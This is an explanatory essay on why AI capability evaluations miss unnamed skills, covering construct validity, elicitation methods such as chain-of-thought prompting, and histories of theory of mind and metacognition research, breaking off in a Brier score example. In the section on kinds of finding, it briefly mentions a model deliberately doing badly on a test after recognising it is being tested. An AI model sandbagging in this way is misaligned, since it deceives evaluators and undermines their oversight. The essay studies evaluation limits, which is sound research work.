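# How capability evaluations miss skills that nobody has named yet

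## How capability evaluations are built and how a skill can escape them

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. AI companies, government institutes and academics run these tests on language models, the text-producing systems behind products like ChatGPT. Most are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. An evaluation suite is the whole set of tests that someone uses to describe or clear a system. The results can have legal consequences. Reuel points out in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* that the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators of whether a model poses systemic risk, and that such models face much heavier obligations.

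People write evaluation tasks for skills they already have a word for. The history of psychology gives some reason to worry about this. Psychologists had no term for theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs and wishes to others, until 1978. Metacognition, or knowing what one knows, also got its name late. People were using both capacities long before they were named. An AI system might likewise have an unnamed skill, meaning a capacity that affects what it can do but for which the evaluation's designers have no established concept.

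### From construct to score

Designers first choose a construct, an attribute such as working memory that testers can't observe directly and must infer from performance. Then they write tasks that should call on it and set a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks and uses one of them, GSM8K, as a worked example. GSM8K's construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, its tasks are grade-school word problems with short answers, and its scoring rule is exact match on the final answer.

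The next step is elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training or effort that testers use to bring out what a system can do. Whether the model may use a calculator is an elicitation choice, and GSM8K's creators gave theirs one. Last, the testers aggregate the results, nearly always by averaging over all items. The draft guidelines announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, group the work into three stages: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running them, and analysing and reporting the results. This order is sensible, but an evaluator could follow it exactly without asking what else the model can do.

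The meaning of a score depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, imagines a system that judges whether film reviews are positive. It finds the film's title, looks up the average rating online and answers "positive" if the rating is above some threshold. It could do quite well without any ability to read sentiment. Reuel gives a real example, GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that developers present as evidence of "graduate-level reasoning". Three subjects and a multiple-choice format seem weak evidence for that claim. NIST considers this kind of mismatch an open problem in AI measurement. Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity.

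Coverage is how much of a system's range of skills a suite's tasks call on. It is separate from validity, so a suite could have poor coverage even if every test in it were valid. Listing more tasks won't fix this, because users can combine tasks at will (Burden's example is solving an equation through Latin poetry) and the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to test. Burden proposes measuring the underlying capabilities that drive performance instead of testing every task. That seems right for the capabilities evaluators have listed, but it misses any they haven't, so some researchers now check coverage against a model's internals with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits the model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once.

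### Four situations

An evaluation suite's ability to detect a skill depends on whether the designers have a name for the skill and whether any test item requires it.

- A skill can be named and tested, like the multi-step arithmetic in GSM8K. The score may mislead, but there is a score.
- It can be named but untested. HELM, a large suite for language models, covers sentiment analysis only through English film reviews and summarisation only through news articles. Its creators describe many such gaps themselves, as Burden notes, so anyone who wants to fill them knows what to write.
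- It can be unnamed but drawn on by some items. Clear examples exist only in hindsight, since somebody has to supply the name first. A reading test from the 1950s that asked why a character fell for a trick would have needed theory of mind, and its author would have filed the question under comprehension.
- It can be unnamed and untested, in which case no result of any kind bears on it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, suggest that a language model trained on genomic data as well as text might spot biological threats that people miss. Nobody can say what to call whatever ability that would take.

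When some items in an evaluation draw on an unnamed skill, the results contain evidence of that skill, but it can be too small to notice in the total score. Suppose a suite has 1,000 items, five of which need the skill. The old model gets one of the five right, and the new model gets all five. The score on those items rises from 20% to 100%, but these four extra correct answers raise the total by only 0.4 percentage points. If the total is near 80%, the standard error of each score is about 1.3 points, so a change of 0.4 looks like noise. Evaluators may not even calculate the error, since Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

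Jo and Wilson (2025) point out in *Position* that an average treats every item as equally informative, so a higher score doesn't show which abilities improved. One alternative they describe is the cognitive diagnostic model, which comes from educational testing. The evaluator makes a matrix with a row for each item and a column for each skill, and marks which skills each item needs. For example, the item 3 + 4 − 1 needs addition and subtraction. In the strict version, a test-taker who has every required skill answers item *i* correctly with probability 1 − *s*<sub>i</sub>, where *s*<sub>i</sub> is the chance of a slip. A test-taker missing even one required skill answers correctly only with the guessing probability *g*<sub>i</sub>.

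This gives a result for each skill, which is better than a single total. But a person still has to write the column headings, so a skill that nobody has named has no column. If a model has all the listed skills and still fails four of those five items, the failures look like slips. Anyone who sees a slip rate of 80% on a few items should at least wonder why, and an average would not have shown it.

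### Chain-of-thought prompting

A suite can also understate a model's abilities when a skill has a name and the suite has good items for it, but the testers' way of asking doesn't bring it out. From outside, this looks the same as a skill nobody has named, because in both cases the model can do more than its results show. When elicitation fails, testers need to put more effort into the existing items, but when a skill has no name, somebody has to notice that there is something to measure.

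The standard example of failed elicitation dates from 2022. Testers at the time usually showed a model a few questions with their answers and then asked a new question. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) kept this format but added reasoning steps to the example answers. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the question is how many he has now. The usual version gave only the answer, 11, while the new one also showed that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. In the paper's illustration, a model then gets a question about how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answers 27 after the usual example and 9, which is correct, after the one with steps.

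Eight such examples were enough to change the GSM8K scores greatly. The number after each model name is its size in parameters, the adjustable values inside the network (B means billion).

| Model | Examples with answers only | Examples with worked steps |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| GPT-3 175B | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| Codex | 19.7% | 63.1% |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| LaMDA 8B | 3.2% | 1.6% |

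Both columns come from the same models, with no retraining in between. PaLM was a base model, trained only to continue text, yet it beat the previous best result of 55%, which had required special training on such problems. Small models gained nothing and produced fluent but illogical steps. Wei and colleagues also tested some more ordinary explanations on LaMDA 137B. It scored 6.4% when the examples had a row of dots in place of the steps, which gives the model the same room to compute, and 6.1% when the steps came after the answer. So the steps themselves seem to have mattered, and they had to come before the answer.

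The concept behind this skill already existed. "Multi-step mathematical reasoning" was the stated construct of GSM8K, and researchers had been training models to write useful intermediate steps since at least 2017, although one could argue that no benchmark had singled out that ability. Testers lacked a simple way to get the behaviour out of a model that already had it, and finding one could depend on who wrote the prompt. In a side experiment on reversing a list of five items, two of the co-authors failed to write a prompt that worked, while a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly.

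Developers now train models to reason in steps, and increasingly small models can do this, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked models 198 hard science questions, 25 times each. Telling a reasoning model to think step by step raised scores by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, but lowered them by 3.3% for Gemini Flash 2.5. Many of the models without built-in reasoning also wrote out steps without being asked. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) pooled results from over 100 papers and ran their own tests, and found that chain-of-thought prompting brought strong gains mainly in mathematics and logic.

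Eliciting a model's skills now depends on how long it may work. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far larger budgets of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points. That sample had only twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models, but scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, rose by a similar 11.9 points on 100 questions. Newer models made better use of the large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget underestimates each new generation of models more than the previous one.

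Tools and set-up also affect scores. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites two scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a benchmark of software tasks, 33% with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy. Readers of published results often can't tell which kind of elicitation was used. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclose whether reasoning was switched on.

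### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart conclude from cases like these that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a capability but not an upper one. A model that breaks into software during a test can do at least that much. When a model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have brought it out, and no principled method exists for telling whether elicitation is as good as it could be. Their main evidence is a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug. Another team then put the same model in a better scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps, and the model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several.

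Passing a test sets a lower bound on a model's ability only if the test is valid, meaning that it measures the skill it is meant to measure. Burden's film-review system, for example, passes without having that skill. Models also do markedly worse on new questions that resemble those in GSM8K, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign that test questions had leaked into training data.

Practice differs from theory on the upper bound. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, gives full credit only to reports that state which scores would indicate that a capability is present or absent. Its strongest form of evidence for absence is a "rule out" threshold. Barnett and Thiergart allow some room for this when the concern is misuse by people. Testers then only have to elicit more capability from the model than an attacker could, and a rule-out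 score assumes that they have. That assumption is reasonable for amateurs, but it looks much weaker for a government, or for anyone once the model's weights have leaked.

Results that stay flat as the token budget grows can strengthen the bet somewhat. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million and gained 0.3 points. They limit this finding to their own protocol and don't rule out larger gains with other tools. So "cannot establish" is logically correct but perhaps a little too strong in practice, at least for skills that people have tried hard to elicit. This reasoning doesn't apply to an unnamed skill, because nobody can set a threshold for it. Barnett and Thiergart accordingly treat not knowing what to look for as a separate limit from weak elicitation.

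### What kind of find is it?

The obvious response is exploratory evaluation, which is testing that starts without a fixed list of skills. It does produce surprising results, but they vary a good deal in how much we can learn from them about skills that nobody has named.

A newly found skill should count as a new kind of skill only if existing concepts don't describe it and scores on the named skills don't predict which systems have it. Otherwise it is easy to commit what psychometricians call the jangle fallacy, which is mistaking a familiar thing for a separate one because it has a different label. The fallacy came up often at the workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), whose participants couldn't agree on what "reasoning" means for an AI system. One of the organisers, Olawale Salaudeen, thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the traits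 that explain AI behaviour are very different from human ones. If so, new kinds of skill should exist, which is a reason to look for them but not evidence that anyone has found one.

A discovery may also be a known skill at an unexpected level, as with the chain-of-thought scores and the buffer overflows. In both cases, the suite included the skill but gave the wrong score for it.

Something newly found in a model may be a failure or a behaviour rather than a skill. A model that solves differential equations but insists that 2.11 is greater than 2.9, an example from the Stanford workshop, has a gap in its abilities. Behaviours are harder to separate from skills. Burden complains that talk of "dangerous capabilities" confuses having an ability with using it, since writing malware is ordinary programming skill used for harm. Some findings involve both a behaviour and a skill. When a model deliberately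 does badly on a test, the poor performance is a behaviour, but the model may first have needed the skill of recognising that it was being tested.

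## Theory of mind: a capacity named in 1978 and tested in children from 1983

The term "theory of mind" comes from work with a chimpanzee. Premack and Woodruff (1978) chose the word "theory" because nobody can directly observe mental states such as wanting, believing or guessing, and because people use them to predict what others will do.

### Sarah and the videotapes

Researchers usually studied problem solving in apes as Wolfgang Köhler had fifty years earlier, by putting food out of a chimpanzee's reach and watching whether the animal would find a way to get it. Premack and Woodruff instead showed a chimpanzee a person with that problem. Their subject, Sarah, was fourteen and had lived in the laboratory since infancy. She watched four 30-second videotapes of an actor in a cage trying to reach bananas that were too high, too far outside the bars, or behind a box (in one version a box loaded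 with cement blocks). The trainer froze the last five seconds of each tape, gave her two photographs, only one of which showed a solution, and left the room to avoid giving her hints. Sarah chose the solution on 21 of 24 trials, and all three mistakes came on the tape with the cement blocks.

She did about as well on problems unrelated to food. She chose a key for an actor locked in a cage, and a burning paper wick for one shivering beside a dead heater. When the photographs showed the same object in three states, such as an unlit, lit or burnt-out wick, she made one mistake in twelve. Premack and Woodruff asked whether apes really had such a narrow idea of a problem, or whether experimenters had only ever given them narrow problems. People who write AI benchmarks could ask the same about their own tests.

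None of this shows that Sarah was thinking about the actor's mind. She might have been completing a familiar sequence of events, or choosing what she would do herself in his place. A test with two actors counted against the second explanation. For Keith, her favourite trainer, Sarah chose the photograph with the good outcome eight times out of eight. For "Bill", an acquaintance she showed no affection for, she chose it twice out of eight and otherwise picked failures, such as Bill falling over the box. Her choices therefore depended on who the actor was, but she could have wanted to see Bill fail without having any view about what he believed.

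Another test came closer to that question but failed. Sarah saw a four-year-old girl and a woman attempt the same six tasks, and the researchers wanted to know whether Sarah would expect the girl to do worse. Sarah mostly predicted that both would succeed. The researchers remembered only afterwards that children of four and a half can do all six tasks.

### The false-belief task

The journal printed the paper with commentaries, which supplied the missing design. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, recount an argument by the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others. Suppose a chimpanzee knows that there is chocolate in a basket and sees somebody looking for food. It can predict that the person will go to the basket from the chocolate's location alone. The facts and the person's beliefs lead to different predictions only when the person is wrong. Bennett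 (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, suggested changing the scene behind the actor's back, for example by letting Sarah see somebody turn a key while the actor was looking elsewhere.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner based a test for children on this idea in 1983. The child hears a story in which a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is out, his mother moves it to another cupboard, and the child has to say where Maxi will look when he comes back. Wimmer and Perner tried two such stories on children between three and nine. None of the three- to four-year-olds gave the right answer in both stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

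Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the story in 1985 so that autistic children could take the test, and their version became the standard.

1. The experimenter introduces two dolls, Sally and Anne, and checks that the child knows which is which.
2. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves.
3. Anne takes the marble out and hides it in her own box.
4. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble.
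5. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning.

The right answer to the main question is the basket. Children who answer from what they know will say the box. The last two questions are meant to identify children who have lost track of the story. If a child answers both correctly and still says that Sally will look in the box, memory doesn't explain the mistake, and the obvious conclusion is that the child doesn't realise Sally can be wrong.

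In the 1985 study, 61 children took this test. It was passed by 23 of the 27 children with no diagnosis (85%), 12 of the 14 with Down syndrome (86%), and only 4 of the 20 autistic children (20%). General intellectual disability therefore couldn't explain the autistic children's result. Later work suggested a more specific difficulty. In the false-photograph task, someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to say what the photograph shows. This task also requires setting aside how things are now, but it doesn't involve a false belief. Bloom and German report that older autistic children pass it and still fail the Sally–Anne task.

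Three-year-olds fail both, so it is hard to tell whether they have trouble with beliefs or with keeping two versions of a scene in mind. This is one of Bloom and German's two reasons for dropping the task as a test of theory of mind. The other is that theory of mind covers much more than false beliefs. In one experiment they describe, two-year-olds needed a parent's help to get a toy from a high shelf. The children named the toy and pointed to it more often if the parent had been out of the room when it was put there. They would fail the Sally–Anne task, yet they were adjusting to what somebody else knew.

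### What exactly was late?

Most of what psychologists named "theory of mind" in 1978 was already familiar. People have always told lies and caught others lying, and both take some grasp of what another person believes. Premack and Woodruff took it for granted that all human adults make such inferences, and their new question was whether anybody else does. The name can't have mattered much, since researchers still use several. Bambini and Lecce (2025), in *At the heart of human communication*, list "folk psychology", "social understanding" and "mindreading" as alternatives, each with a slightly different focus.

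Child psychologists also had part of the concept. Jean Piaget had argued since the 1920s that young children are egocentric, meaning they have trouble taking any point of view but their own. In his best-known test of this, he asked children what a doll would see from the far side of a model landscape. That is close to theory of mind, but it concerns what someone sees, not what someone wrongly believes. Piaget also thought that young children confuse thoughts with things, but better tests proved him wrong. According to OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, even three-year-olds are good at telling a thought about a dog from a dog. According to the same entry, the chimpanzee paper prompted researchers to ask when children acquire a theory of mind.

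So researchers had mainly been missing a measure and the idea that somebody might lack this ability. They produced a good test only five years after the commentators explained what one would need. It used a story, a few props and a piece of chocolate, so Piaget could have run it in 1930.

Perhaps nobody did so because the ability was too common to notice. Premack and Woodruff expected readers to see the actor as wanting the bananas so naturally that they would wonder who could see the scene any other way. Most mental tests were also meant to measure differences between people, and an ability that every adult has produces no differences in adults' scores. Once the subject was a chimpanzee, it was no longer obvious that the subject would have the ability.

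Before 1978, theory of mind was only partly an unnamed skill, because a test designer who thought of it could have described it in everyday words, such as "knowing when somebody is mistaken". That makes it a weaker precedent than it first appears. It still shows that a field can spend decades on testing without measuring a central skill that its own members use all day. But it can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because theory of mind is famous for having succeeded as a construct. Psychologists have surely proposed other constructs late and then dropped them, and an estimate would have to count those too.

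Hindsight also makes the gap look more obvious than it was. Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021), in *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, describe hindsight bias, or the "curse of knowledge", as the tendency to let what we know now influence our judgement of what a less informed person would think. In an experiment they cite, adults heard that somebody had moved Vicky's violin to a different container while she was outside. Those who knew which container it was in were worse at predicting where Vicky would look than those who didn't. Anyone who wonders today how the psychologists of 1970 could have missed theory of mind is in much the same position as the adults who knew where the violin was.

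Another weakness of the comparison with AI is that the people who named theory of mind had one themselves, so they could check the concept against their own experience. Evaluators couldn't do that for a skill that no human has. They might well take longer to notice it, but we can't estimate how much longer from a human precedent.

### How a change of method changed the finding

For about twenty years, the standard view was that children understand false beliefs from around age four. Ghrear and colleagues count hundreds of replications in which three-year-olds fail false-belief tests and children of about four and a half to five tend to pass. Researchers later began to watch where children looked, without asking them anything.

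In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that even 15-month-olds seemed to understand false beliefs. Infants look longer at things that surprise them, and these infants looked longer when an actor searched for an object somewhere other than where she had reason to believe it was.

A related method records where children look before the actor moves. In a version for two-year-olds that Scott and Baillargeon (2009) describe, an actor watches a toy bear hide an object in the left-hand box. A phone rings behind her, and while she is turned away the bear takes the object out and leaves with it. When she turns back, most children look at the door above the left-hand box, where she would wrongly expect the object to be. Moll, Kane and McGowan (2016) studied children's faces instead. Three-year-olds frowned or bit their lips more when somebody approached a scene with a false belief about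 it than when that person had a true belief or didn't know.

In *False belief in infancy*, Heyes reviewed more than 20 of the infant experiments and argued that low-level novelty could explain the results, meaning the infants may have been responding to how unfamiliar a scene looked rather than to anyone's beliefs. Ghrear and colleagues note that several laboratories then failed to replicate some of the findings. Poulin-Dubois and Rakoczy (2018) considered the matter open and wanted the two camps to run a large study together.

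Airenti (2015), in *Theory of mind*, accepts that infants have sensible expectations about other people but denies that this amounts to a theory of mind, since a 15-month-old who passes a looking test still can't plan or understand a deception. She also warns against letting "theory of mind" come to mean whatever theory-of-mind tests measure. That seems a danger here, because both camps can protect their position by deciding which test is the proper one.

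Other researchers doubt that four-year-olds understand false beliefs. Medical Xpress (2021) reports research by William Fabricius and colleagues in which Maxi's story has three boxes, one of which never holds any chocolate. Young children split evenly between the two boxes that are empty at the end. This suggests that their reasoning is roughly that Maxi didn't see the move, so he doesn't know where the chocolate is, so he will look in the wrong box. With only two boxes, the same reasoning produces the correct answer, because the only wrong box is the one where Maxi left the chocolate.

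Results on true-belief tasks also support the view that children don't really understand beliefs until after six. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) describe these tasks as the same story as in false-belief tasks, except that the character watches the object move. Three-year-olds usually pass this easier version, but many four- and five-year-olds fail it.

Ghrear and colleagues changed another detail and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They told 230 children stories with four boxes. In half of the stories the children learned where the object had gone, as in the standard task, and in the other half they learned only that somebody had moved it. When they didn't know the new location, three-year-olds did as well as five- and six-year-olds. The standard task may therefore measure how well children can ignore what they know. But the children might have named the original box in the second kind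 of story only because they had no definite reason to name any other.

| Method | Who seems to understand false beliefs |
|---|---|
| Looking time after the actor searches | 15-month-olds |
| Direction of gaze before the actor searches | Two-year-olds |
| Facial signs of suspense | Three-year-olds |
| Question in words, new location withheld | Three-year-olds |
| Question in words, two boxes | Children of about four and a half to five |
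| Third box, or a true-belief control | Children over six |

These claims can't all be right about the same ability. The task may be the most heavily studied in child psychology, so a lack of data doesn't explain the disagreement.

Research on apes changed in a similar way. Thirty years after Sarah's tests, Call and Tomasello (2008) found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand what others want, see and know, but none that they understand false beliefs. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye and colleagues tracked the eyes of chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans as they watched films of a person in a King Kong suit, and found that the apes anticipated actions based on a false belief. As with chain-of-thought prompting, the new result came from a new way of testing the same subjects, although eye movements are harder to interpret than answers to arithmetic problems.

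### Language models take the test

AI researchers could test language models for theory of mind with the task already used for children, because a false-belief story is text. By 2018 some of them had turned that task into a benchmark. The best-known results are from the psychologist Michal Kosinski, who wrote 40 new false-belief tasks and gave them to eleven models (2024). Each task had eight versions, including some in which the character knows the truth, and a model had to get all eight right. A model that guessed between two answers would do so at most once in 256 attempts. The older models solved none of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75%, about the same as six-year-old children.

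Kosinski had posted an early version of this work in February 2023, and Tomer Ullman replied that month with altered versions of the test items. In one of Kosinski's stories, a person reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn without looking inside, and so should believe that the bag contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that the popcorn was visible, but GPT-3.5 still answered that the person would believe it was chocolate.

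Voudouris, who applies methods from animal psychology to AI systems, compares such a model to a cat that a Victorian naturalist saw opening a latched door. The cat might have understood latches, copied people, or learned the trick by trial and error, and only testing it on a different door would show which. A model might likewise have seen the test stories in its training data, or be responding to some feature of the wording unrelated to beliefs. Even extra white space in the prompt could change some models' answers.

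Ullman's result was good evidence about GPT-3.5, but later models handle such changes better. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people on a range of theory-of-mind tests. GPT-4 matched or beat the human participants on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but had trouble recognising faux pas.

In 2025 Winnie Street and colleagues tested longer chains of mental states, of the kind "I think that you believe that she knows". GPT-4 performed at adult level overall and better than adults on six-step chains. Premack and Woodruff had remarked in 1978 that about four steps are enough to make people uncomfortable. This looks like a known skill at an unexpected level, since psychologists already had the concept and knew roughly where the human limit was.

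Other results suggest that a model can identify what somebody believes without using that to predict what they will do. In SimpleToM, a benchmark that Yuling Gu and colleagues published in 2024, a typical story has a shopper pick up a closed can of crisps that has gone mouldy inside. GPT-4o and similar models nearly always said correctly that the shopper didn't know about the mould, but GPT-4o correctly predicted what the shopper would do next only 49.5% of the time. Its score rose to 93.5% when the testers reminded it of its answer about the shopper's knowledge and had it reason step by step. So the model had the skill, and the low score was largely due to a failure to elicit it. A user who doesn't know to give the reminder would still get the bad predictions.

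Developers have since replaced all the models that produced these figures, and researchers now debate what a high score means. Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues (2026), in *Theory Trace Card*, object that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models use only false-belief stories. Psychologists usually distinguish reasoning about beliefs and intentions from understanding emotions and social motives, and false-belief stories test only the former. A "theory of mind" benchmark can therefore leave out half of the construct, and people then mistake a high score for broad social competence. In 2025, Bambini and Lecce still described the theory of mind of language models as limited, even though Street and colleagues had just reported adult-level scores. The two claims are easier to reconcile if they concern different parts of the ability.

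### Does a human construct apply to a model?

One might also doubt that "theory of mind" refers to anything in a language model, however well the model scores. Research on people gives this doubt some support. Bloom and German point out that typical three-year-olds and older autistic children get the same result on the Sally–Anne task, even though the three-year-olds are much better at conversation, pretending and influencing what others do. If one score can mean two different things among children, it could easily mean a third in a model.

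Researchers had a similar argument about apes. *Chimpanzee minds* suggests that humans and chimpanzees may share an old system for spotting regularities in behaviour, and that only humans evolved a second one that interprets the same behaviour in terms of minds. An ape could then act just as a person would without thinking about beliefs. Bennett had proposed in 1978 that crediting an animal with beliefs about beliefs is justified when it would otherwise need an extremely complex set of rules about behaviour. That test is reasonable for a chimpanzee but less convincing for a language model, which can learn complex rules much more easily because it has billions of parameters and was trained on an enormous number of stories about people making mistakes.

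Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that the answer depends on what one thinks a construct is, and compares three accounts.

The psychologist Denny Borsboom defends a causal account of measurement, in which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Freiesleben finds this account hard to apply to language models, because it is unclear what having theory of mind would involve beyond behaving as if one had it. Studies of models' internal workings might eventually answer this question, but so far they have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

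Under the inferential account, only the conclusions that people draw from a score need to be justified. This leaves open what exists, but Freiesleben complains that the account gives little help in working out what the test measures.

Freiesleben prefers the nomological account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. On this view, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of relations to other constructs and to test results. Children's false-belief scores, for example, correlate with their language ability, their relationships with other children and how well they do at school. The worry about models is then that one might pass every false-belief test even though the other relations in the network don't hold for it, in which case "theory of mind" would be a misleading name for what it has.

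Freiesleben replies that evaluators should still begin with the human network and then check whether it holds in models. People who read that a model has theory of mind will take the words in their ordinary sense, so that is the sense to test. If the relations differ in models, researchers can revise the network. Checking should also be easier than with people, because researchers can give the same model any number of further tests, while few children would complete so many. Other researchers warn of anthropocentric bias, the habit of judging every system by human standards, and starting from a human network risks that.

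Still, the reply seems right for constructs that already have a name, since it turns a philosophical dispute into something researchers can test. It helps less with an unnamed skill, which has no place in the network, just as it had no column in the cognitive diagnostic model.

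## Metacognition: knowing what one knows

Theory of mind went untested for decades, but psychologists were collecting data on metacognition, the capacity to judge and steer one's own thinking, long before they had a concept or name for it. In the 1880s, Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow asked people how confident they felt about small differences in sensation. A generation later, V. A. C. Henmon concluded that confident answers were right more often, but that confidence alone was an unreliable guide, as Fleming and Lau (2014) recount in *How to measure metacognition*. According to Katyal and Fleming (2024), in *The future of metacognition research*, these early researchers didn't treat confidence as evidence of a distinct ability.

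Larner (2021), in *Functional Cognitive Disorders (FCD)*, traces the idea of "knowing about knowing" back to Aristotle. William James came close to the modern version in 1890, in a chapter reprinted on the website Classics in the History of Psychology. He describes trying to recall a forgotten name. The gap in memory isn't empty, because wrong names feel wrong at once, and the gap for "Spalding" feels different from the gap for "Bowles". James used the example to argue that "namelessness is compatible with existence". Philosophers had often warned that having a word for something doesn't prove that it exists, but James thought they had overlooked the opposite mistake of assuming that a mental state without a name isn't there.

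James ran no experiments on this, and the behaviourists who dominated the following decades mostly avoided anything they couldn't observe. As late as 1970, Endel Tulving and Stephen Madigan complained in a review that no theory of memory explained how people can estimate their chances of remembering something.

### Hart's test of the feeling of knowing

In *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, Hart (1965) used a three-step procedure to test whether people who can't recall an answer are right when they feel that they know it.

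1. The person tries to answer general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system.
2. For each question they got wrong or left blank, they predict whether they would recognise the right answer.
3. They then take a multiple-choice test on those questions. For the planet question the options are Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter.

Hart ran two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, and found the feeling of knowing relatively accurate. Dozens of studies followed. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, describe the usual result as reliably above chance but far from perfect. In one of their own experiments, 32 students recognised 49% of the answers they had failed to recall, and the correlation between feeling and recognition was 0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation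 is weak partly because of the test, in which a student who knows nothing about an item can still guess the answer or rule out the other options.

Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, found a subtler flaw in the procedure. Suppose the question is which principality lies between France and Spain. The experimenter moves on if the person answers "Andorra", but if the person answers "Liechtenstein", the experimenter asks how likely they are to recognise the right name. The person may have felt equally sure of either answer, and being asked hints that the answer was wrong. The experimenter in effect assumed that people who are right also know that they are right, which is part of what the experiment should have tested.

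Koriat also disagreed with Hart about where the feeling comes from. In Koriat's account, people search for the answer, notice how much comes to mind and how easily, and infer from that whether they know it. If the search brings up a lot of wrong material, they will feel that they know something they don't. Hart had assumed an internal monitor that directly detects whether an item is in memory. Koriat rejects this idea and compares it to checking a computer's directory for a file's name without opening the file. Koriat's three experiments supported inference over direct access. The same dispute has since come up about language models.

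### Flavell's terms and a theory of monitoring and control

The terms "metamemory" and "metacognition" came from research on children. The developmental psychologist John Flavell introduced the first in 1971 and widened it to the second in 1976. Larner quotes his definition, which covers knowledge of one's own cognitive processes and products "or anything related to them".

In a 1979 article, Flavell described children who studied some material until they said they were ready to recall it. The older children usually did recall everything, but the younger ones usually didn't. An ordinary memory test with a fixed study time would have shown only that younger children remember less, not that they also stop studying too soon, because the experimenter would have decided when they stopped.

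*Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) gave the field its standard theory. It divides thinking into an object level, which does the remembering or reasoning, and a meta level, which holds a model of the object level. Information flows both ways between them, which the paper compares to a telephone handset. The meta level receives information about how the work is going (monitoring, like listening) and starts, changes or stops the work (control, like speaking). A student monitors by noticing that they haven't absorbed a chapter, and exercises control by rereading it.

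Adults are worse at judging what they know than one might expect. Nelson and Narens describe a 1988 experiment in which Nelson and Leonesio told college students to study each item until they were sure they would get everything right on a later test. The students recalled 49% of the items. They had only one study session, and people do learn some things thoroughly, so the figure probably understates how well people do in ordinary life.

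The best early evidence that metacognition is separate from memory came from patients. Katyal and Fleming cite studies from the 1980s suggesting that some brain lesions impair people's judgements about their memory while leaving the memory itself intact. If that is right, memory scores don't predict who has good metacognition, which is one of the two conditions for calling something a new kind of skill. The other is that existing concepts don't describe it, and metacognition meets this condition less clearly. Anyone who had ever had a word on the tip of their tongue could have described the feeling of knowing, even if no theory included it.

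### What an accuracy score leaves out

Most AI benchmarks count right answers, so they can't detect metacognition. Two models could each answer 70% of a set of questions correctly and give a confidence score after each answer. Model A gives 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.3 whenever it is wrong, while Model B always gives 0.7. Their accuracy is the same, but only Model A's scores let a user tell which answers to check.

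The Brier score captures this difference. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, squares the gap between that number and the stated confidence, and averages the squares over all questions, so a lower score is better.

- Model A: 0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.007 + 0.027 = 0.034
- Model B: 0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

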